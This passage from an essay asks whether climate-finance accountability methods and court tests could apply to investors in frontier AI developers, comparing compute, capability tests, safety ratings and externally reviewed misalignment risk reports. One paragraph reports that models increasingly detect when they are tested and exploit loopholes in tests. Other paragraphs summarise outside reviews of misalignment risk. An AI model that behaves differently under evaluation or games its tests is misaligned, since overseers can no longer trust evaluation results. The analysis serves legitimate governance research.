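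Like financed emissions, the figure measures the investor's exposure to the developer, not how much the investment adds to the danger. But 5% of a company's emissions is a real quantity of gas, whereas this catastrophe can't be divided into shares because it either happens in full or not at all.

The result is also only as reliable as the 1% risk estimate, however precisely the investor's ownership share is known. If one expert thinks the developer's risk is 0.01% and another thinks it is 10%, the investor's share of that risk is somewhere between one in 200,000 and one in 200. The ownership share is more precise, and may become easier to calculate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has filed the American registration statement for selling shares to the public, and a listed company's market value is public.

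An investor can still compare holdings despite some of this disagreement, because overestimating every developer's risk by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. But experts who disagree about the overall level of risk may well disagree about which developer is the most dangerous.

New share issues create a further problem by lowering the calculated share of risk for investors that don't buy any. If the developer issues new shares equal to a quarter of the existing ones, such an investor's stake falls from 5% to 4%. Its calculated share of the risk falls by a fifth, although its money is still in the company and the developer now has more to spend.

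### Training compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It has a common unit, and anyone with the records can add it up afterwards. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An investor with 5% of a developer that used 10²⁶ operations could report 5 × 10²⁴ as its share.

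More compute has generally made models more capable, but the connection is weakening. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly came from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power when it answers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined why Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in METR's main analysis, scores on a combined index of capabilities rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so an investor tracking only training compute would have missed the acceleration.

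Compute figures are also hard to get. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the commercially sensitive information that the company can't share publicly. Even a rough figure would help an investor identify the few companies able to train the most powerful models. It would be much less useful for telling a careful company from a careless one if both had similar amounts of compute.

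### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers and outside evaluators test whether a model can do harmful things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or carry out AI research without people. These tests measure dangerous abilities more directly than compute does, but the best models are becoming too capable for the tests to find their limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on information from Anthropic.

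The problem has continued since then. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report. Models score so close to the maximum on a saturated test that it can no longer register improvement, so an investor relying on one would see flat scores while the models became more capable.

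A good test result may be misleading too. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. The risk also depends on whether the model would use the capability and on what would stop the model or its user. There is no accepted way to combine scores on hacking and biology tests, let alone to add up the scores of different developers.

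### Ratings of safety practices

Another option is to grade the developer instead of its models. A rater can check whether a company has a plan for dangerous capabilities, tests its models before release and gives outsiders access. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated plans for dangerous capabilities in 2025, which is enough for a comparison. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, already gives leading developers letter grades.

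Joining the Net-Zero Banking Alliance raised banks' environmental ratings but had no measurable effect on their lending to high-emission sectors. If ratings of AI developers reward written plans, developers could likewise raise their ratings without changing what they do.

The rater also has to decide how much each practice matters. Mowshowitz describes an exchange between the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's record. Calvin listed nine criticisms, including Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended that change as necessary for flexibility and replied with his own list of costly safety measures, such as strong safeguards against bioweapons. Both lists describe the same company over about a year, and a rater would have to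 weight every item on them to produce a grade.

### Risk reports that outsiders check

In a risk report, a developer explains how its models might cause a catastrophe and why it thinks they won't. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 raised the company's rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

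These ratings are hard to use in a calculation. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". An investor would have to turn these phrases into numbers before calculating a 5% share. A change from "very low" to "low" also does not show whether the risk has doubled or grown tenfold.

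In an outside review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 report that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. One problem was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

In METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An investor learns little from a finding of low risk if the methods might have produced it even when the risk was higher. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review,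 though it redacted nothing.

METR had far more access for its next assessment, but much of what it learned did not reach the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators considered most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

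Even with that access, METR could not measure the acceleration precisely. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how hard it assumed the test tasks were, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from these figures would require many more assumptions.

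An auditor who verifies a company's emissions can check its fuel bills using an agreed method. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no agreed method for the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims about it are too imprecise to verify. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the field first needs far more evidence, which investigators should publish so that other scientists can judge it. Investors can't easily act as these investigators, since Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company.

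METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) may be the most useful template so far for an investor choosing between developers. It assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one pilot exercise. But it covered only the risk from misaligned AI agents inside those companies, over a single month, and it depended on the companies' cooperation.

| Measure | Common unit? | Can be added up? | Can outsiders check it? | Connection to the harm |
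|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of CO2 | Yes | Yes, apart from double counting | Largely | Roughly proportional to warming |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | Only with the developer's records | Loose, and getting looser |
| Capability tests | Only within one test | No | Yes, if they have access to the model | Shows some of what a model can do |
| Safety ratings | Only within one rating | No | In part | Unproven |
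| Reviewed risk reports | No | No | Only those with access | Direct, but based on judgment |

### Is a poor measure better than none?

The early users of PCAF's method faced a similar objection, but they published rough estimates because even these showed where emissions were concentrated. Investors in AI could similarly ask every developer for its training compute, test results and an outside review, and would at least learn which developers refused to answer. Investors that wait for a reliable measure will probably keep treating the risk as zero.

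A steelmaker's emissions are a definite quantity, and a bank can replace its rough estimate of them once the steelmaker publishes its own figure. The bank may never get the evidence to correct an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A figure like 0.05% also looks small and exact, so an investment committee could use it to approve a deal it would otherwise have questioned. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, while acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

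A measure based on disclosure can also make developers look worse for being honest. When Anthropic discovered the gap in its bioweapons filters, it downgraded its own verdict from February. A developer that published nothing would have had no downgrade on its record. PCAF fills gaps in the data with sector averages, but an investor in AI would do better to assume the worst about a developer that discloses nothing, so that silence counts against it.

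These objections rule out a single total for "financed risk", because nobody could tell whether an investor had met a target to cut it by 5% a year. The objections are much weaker against separate indicators that an investor uses only to decide which developers to question first. Compute and test results are good enough for that, if the investor treats a test result as the minimum a model can do. The investor could also ask for easily verified items, such as an outside review of each risk report that states whether the developer removed any evidence that mattered to the conclusions.

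## Would the climate tests reach those who finance AI developers?

The climate cases depended on whether the law or standard covered the risk, whether the harm followed from the company's own activity, whether the company could influence that harm, whether competitors would have stepped in, and what benchmark defined adequate conduct. No court appears to have applied these tests to anyone who finances AI, so the answers below are inferences from the climate rulings unless a source is named. They suggest that an investor supplying both money and computing power is the most exposed, and a fund that buys a few existing shares is the least.

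### Who pays for advanced AI

Venture capital for AI companies rose from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024, according to the OECD, and AI accounted for 56% of all venture capital by the third quarter of 2025. Most of these companies don't build the most powerful models. Those that build them also draw on loans, their owners' profits and deals with suppliers, on very different terms.

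Lenders often finance a data centre rather than the AI developer. In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl announced a $27 billion data centre project in Louisiana. The funds took an 80% stake, and bond investors provided part of the money.

A minority shareholder may have no say in a company's decisions. Court filings reported by *The New York Times* in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights and no seat on the board.

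Strategic investors also sell the developer what it needs. In November 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which would run it on Nvidia's chips. That is at least twice what the two companies would invest.

### What the OECD and the UN ask of financiers

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance sorts companies into suppliers of inputs, developers and users. Suppliers of inputs include banks, venture capital funds and other providers of capital, as well as cloud companies and chipmakers. A company like Google, which invests in a developer, sells it computing and builds its own models, has the duties of more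 than one group.

The guidance is voluntary, but national contact points can use it when they handle complaints. An AI investor that operates in an adhering country could therefore already face a complaint like the one against ING.

If a developer looks risky, its funders should ask which standards it has committed to, which serious risks it has found and how it ranked them, what it is doing about them and by when, and how it checks the results. If it doesn't answer, they can keep pressing and use outside assessments, such as safety ratings, in the meantime. The OECD suggests that investors raise concerns directly, coordinate with other investors and file shareholder resolutions. If those steps fail, investors can vote against directors or sell their holdings.

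The guidance lets each company decide which risks matter most. OECD Watch, which lobbied for stronger text, was disappointed that the guidance does not identify AI's risks, though it does give chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as an example of a high-risk use. Under the guidance, developers should also monitor very severe but unlikely risks as well as milder, more likely ones.

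The UN human rights office works on technology companies through its B-Tech project. In 2023 the project published a tool for institutional investors, who can have "a unique influence" over technology companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In November 2025 it began a partnership with Project Liberty Institute to write further guidance for technology investors, drawing on lessons from climate finance (Project Liberty Institute, 2025). The work is mainly about personal data. Swissnex's *Beyond Algorithms and Capital*, an account of an April 2026 consultation in Tokyo, mentions privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression, but not weapons or loss of control. The UN's general principles are relevant to an investor worried about a catastrophe, but its AI guidance is of limited help.

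Researchers, too, have paid the subject little attention. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), based on roundtables with 62 institutional investors, aims to fill that gap.

### Is the risk covered?

TotalEnergies argued that the word "environment" in the vigilance law did not include the climate. AI's worst risks would not raise this problem, because a pandemic started with the help of an AI model would plainly harm people's health, which the law protects. The parties would instead dispute whether the danger is real enough to include in a company's risk map.

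The Paris court could cite a European human rights judgment and an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, and nobody disputed that TotalEnergies' emissions contribute to warming. A judge in an AI case would lack that support. No international court appears to have ruled on catastrophic risk from AI. The *International AI Safety Report* resembles the UN climate panel's assessments in form, but experts still disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI. The risk of misuse is easier to establish because developers acknowledge it themselves when they test their models for the ability to help make weapons and install filters to prevent it, much as TotalEnergies acknowledged climate risks by listing them in its own plan.

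Disagreement among experts might hurt a claimant less than it seems. The Hague Court of Appeal refused to apply the precautionary principle to Shell because everyone accepted the danger and only the size of the emissions cut was uncertain. With AI the danger itself is uncertain, which is what the principle was designed for. According to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, a June 2026 report by the UN human rights office recommends that states follow the principle and refrain from using AI, or prohibit it, in high-risk settings such as policing, border control and the military where they can't effectively reduce the risks. Applying the principle to the training of a powerful model, or to a company that pays for it, would extend it considerably.

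A more practical obstacle is that most of the money behind the leading AI developers is American, and neither French nor Dutch law would easily reach it. The French law could apply to BNP Paribas if the bank lent to an AI data centre, but not to Nvidia or a Californian venture fund, which have their head offices elsewhere. The one obvious candidate under Dutch law is ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral in September 2025 for about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategic committee.

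### Does the harm result from the money?

The Paris court held that customers' emissions *result from* TotalEnergies' activities because the oil the company extracts will almost inevitably be burned. For AI finance, the causal chain has two links, from the money to the model and from the model to the harm.

The first link can be stronger than in the oil cases. A large oil company can pay for a new field out of its profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors to pay for much of their growth. A strategic investor is closest to the model because it provides both money and the computers used to train it. A lender to a data centre may not know whether the computers will train a dangerous model or answer routine questions. An investor who buys shares from another investor gives the developer no money.

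The second link is much weaker. Burning oil always produces emissions, but millions of people can use a model without causing a catastrophe, because its effect depends on what they do with it. A claimant could answer that a model able to help build a weapon is dangerous as soon as training ends, and that the vigilance law requires measures against risks, not only certain harm. This is a reasonable reading, but the Paris judgment doesn't establish it, since the court relied on how certain the emissions were.

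The Dutch rules on dangerous situations may suit AI better than they suited climate change. A developer that skips a precaution is like someone who leaves a cellar hatch open. Most people will come to no harm, but the precaution may be a small burden compared with the harm from a possible accident.

Suppose that a precaution costs $50 million a year and halves the yearly chance of an accident that would kill a million people. The numbers are invented, but in a case like this, whether the precaution is justified depends heavily on the estimated chance of the accident.

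| Yearly chance without the precaution | Expected lives saved per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | $100,000 |
| 0.001% | 5 | $10 million |
| 0.0001% | 0.5 | $100 million |

American transport regulators value a life saved at roughly $13 million. By that measure, the precaution is worth its cost in the first two rows but not in the third. Two experts could therefore disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred and still agree that a careful developer would take the precaution. They would be much less likely to agree on stopping development, which costs far more.

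The financier's own involvement is a separate question. Under the OECD's guidance, contribution still has to be substantial. In one example of what that could mean, a company sells worker-monitoring software with too few safeguards to a customer with a record of union busting, and the OECD treats the seller as contributing to the harm. The seller would not have contributed if it had sold the same software to a university for a study and the university had then misused it on its own staff, because the seller would have had no reason to expect the misuse. By analogy, an investor that funds a developer after a serious and public safety failure, and asks for no changes, is more likely to be contributing than one that funded the same developer before the failure.

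### Can the financier influence the developer?

A bank that lends directly to a developer can set conditions that must be met before it pays out the loan. One possible condition comes from the OECD's advice to developers, which says that a company that isn't confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one first. A bank that lends to the owner of a data centre has less influence over the developer renting it, because the bank's contract is with the owner. The bank could ask the owner to put safety terms in the lease, but a developer renting billions of dollars' worth of computing may be able to refuse them.

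Minority shareholders have little voting power at some of the largest companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't pass a resolution he opposes. ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech* is more optimistic, and quotes Andrea Armeni of New York University, who thinks investors with a small stake in Anthropic can have "an outsized voice". That seems to depend on the terms of the investment, because the article also stresses the need for governance provisions that give them a voice at board level.

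Investors have some influence over AI companies when they act together. A coalition of investors on ethical AI contacted companies that had not published AI principles, and the OECD reports that these efforts helped push 14 more of them to do so. The coalition has since grown to 64 investors with $11.3 trillion in assets. The trade publication Sustainable Investor reports that 52 of 76 companies had responded to the coalition, but that the big American cloud companies, which are among the companies whose conduct matters most, "elude dialogue". Publishing principles is also an easy request to meet, and banks' net-zero pledges showed how little a general promise can change.

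A strategic investor keeps its influence after the deal because the developer needs its chips or servers every day. The OECD suggests that suppliers restrict services, such as running servers or providing updates, when a customer won't address a harm. But a contract may oblige the supplier to deliver, and the supplier earns more as the developer grows. Microsoft would risk $30 billion of sales if it pressed Anthropic too hard.

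If a court followed the Paris judgment and looked for influence as well as causation, an investor with no votes would have a fair defence. It would not have that defence under the UN and OECD standards. An investor could most easily gain influence before investing, by refusing to buy shares that come without a vote or a right to safety information.

### Would other funders step in?

ING's main defence is that others would replace any financing it withdrew, and an AI investor could argue the same. AI now attracts more than half of all venture capital, so a leading developer that loses one funder will probably find another. If an investor withdraws $10 billion from a $30 billion funding round and others replace 80% of that $10 billion, the developer is $2 billion short, or about 7% of the round. It might then train its next model a little later, but it might also cut its safety research, in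 which case the withdrawal would have made things worse.

Only some of the conditions that made the bans on coal finance work hold for AI. Few investors can provide $10 billion at once, so a developer has few alternatives. But those who can are competing to invest, whereas many banks had little to lose by leaving coal.

Funders can impose conditions instead of withdrawing, and the possibility that a developer will refinance elsewhere is a weaker defence against a demand that they do so. A developer will usually accept a condition that costs less than finding new money. If replacing a $10 billion loan would raise the interest rate by half a percentage point, switching would cost the developer $50 million a year. It therefore has a reason to accept the precaution in the earlier example, even if another bank would lend without it. It would probably not accept a six-month delay to a new model,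 which could cost billions.

Suppliers of computing are harder to replace than suppliers of money. The OECD notes that only a handful of companies develop general-purpose AI or make the chips for it, and that their customers may find it difficult or impossible to leave them. It calls such companies "control points" and recommends concentrating due diligence on them. A chipmaker could therefore demand more of a developer than a bank could, though developers are trying to avoid depending on a single supplier. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so it could probably move some of its work if one of them stopped supplying it.

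The total risk can also rise if a careless developer takes over a careful one's customers, so funders have a reason to prefer setting conditions that several developers accept over withdrawing funding from one.

### Is there a Paris Agreement for AI?

Governments have not agreed on a limit for AI comparable to the Paris temperature goals, either on the probability of a catastrophe or on how capable a model may become. PRI, a UN-backed investor network, reports that participants in the first UN dialogue on AI governance wanted rules that can adapt as the technology changes. Adaptable rules are sensible policy, but the preference for them makes a fixed limit less likely.

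A court would have to look for a standard in other texts.

| Possible benchmark | Whom it covers | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies that made them | A promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company can't keep severe risks below a threshold | Each company sets its own threshold |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Developers that sign | A list of risks to assess, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Each signatory defines acceptable risk |
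| California's frontier AI act (SB 53), 2025 | Developers of the most powerful models, with most duties on the largest | A definition of catastrophe: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | How likely a catastrophe may be |
| OECD guidance on AI, 2026 | Developers, users and financiers | Steps for due diligence | Which risks come first, and any limit |

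Only the OECD's guidance addresses financiers directly, but an investor could make compliance with the others a condition of funding. The California act is useful for this because large developers are already legally required to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The investor could make the same requirement a funding condition and add an outside check.

These texts could probably support a general duty. The Hague Court of Appeal used voluntary standards as evidence that Shell had to limit its emissions, and a judge could use the Seoul commitments as evidence that a responsible developer tests for dangerous capabilities and installs safeguards before release. The judge also would not have to divide the duty among companies, as with a global emissions cut, because one developer's safeguards do not limit another's.

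The texts are much weaker on when a developer must stop. Companies that set their own thresholds can also move them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Letting a company interpret its own promise can lead to disputes, such as ING's over what counts as a "new" oil field.

Detailed rules can also help the defendant. Germany's highest civil court dismissed the claims against carmakers partly because EU law already regulated emissions from new cars. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer and its funders could argue that legislators have already decided what the law should require. The Dutch appeal court rejected this kind of defence from Shell. It might do so again, because the AI Act regulates developers and barely covers what their funders owe to others.

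### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The claim is against developers, not their funders. Google has invested in Anthropic, but the plaintiffs object to the models Google itself builds.

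The nonprofits suing the AI developers rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint alleges five such practices, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence. When the suit was reported, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had responded.

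The complaint quotes the companies' own executives on the danger, and an investor who has read the same warnings can hardly call a catastrophe unforeseeable. The suit also targets five competitors, so if it succeeded, none of them could take over another's work, although developers elsewhere still could. The complaint disputes that development is "inevitable", a claim close to the substitution argument that helped Shell.

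A ruling for the plaintiffs would remove one of the funders' best defences, that they are financing a lawful activity, but it would not by itself make them liable. Lenders would also have a commercial reason to act, because a developer that can't release new models may not be able to repay them.

### Is AI easier or harder than climate change?

AI may be an easier case than climate change for three reasons. Millions of companies and households emit greenhouse gases, but only a few companies can train the most powerful models, and they depend on a small group of investors, cloud companies and chipmakers. A coalition of ten or twenty funders could therefore cover much of the field. If a catastrophe happened, investigators might trace it to one model, and so to one developer and its backers, whereas nobody can trace a flood to one emitter. Developers can also become safer and stay in business,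 like the Brazilian beef company that BNP Paribas financed. That is harder for an oil company, whose product is itself the problem.

Tracing harm to a particular model helps victims claim compensation, but this argument is limited because nobody knows in advance which model will cause a catastrophe, and if the catastrophe is large enough, there may be nobody able to pay.

Those who think AI is a harder case than climate change can point to the disputed probability of harm. A judge can order a company to prevent harm that scientists agree is happening, but would be much more reluctant to do so for harm that some experts consider very unlikely. AI's benefits are also large and hard to separate from its dangers. Wind power can replace some of the energy from oil, whereas the knowledge of biology that lets a model help design a drug may also let it help design a pathogen. The OECD compares AI's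 potential to that of the industrial revolution and advises companies to consider a system's benefits when choosing how to reduce its risks. An order to stop funding a developer would sacrifice those benefits for a reduction in risk that nobody can measure.

This objection is much stronger against a ban on finance than against conditions such as filters, outside testing and incident reports, which preserve most of the benefits and cost little next to a $10 billion investment. Under the tests from the climate cases, a claimant would have the best chance by asking a strategic investor to require these conditions, because that investor has the closest link to the model and the most influence, and a rival can't easily replace it. A demand that a pension fund sell its shares would fail nearly all of the tests.
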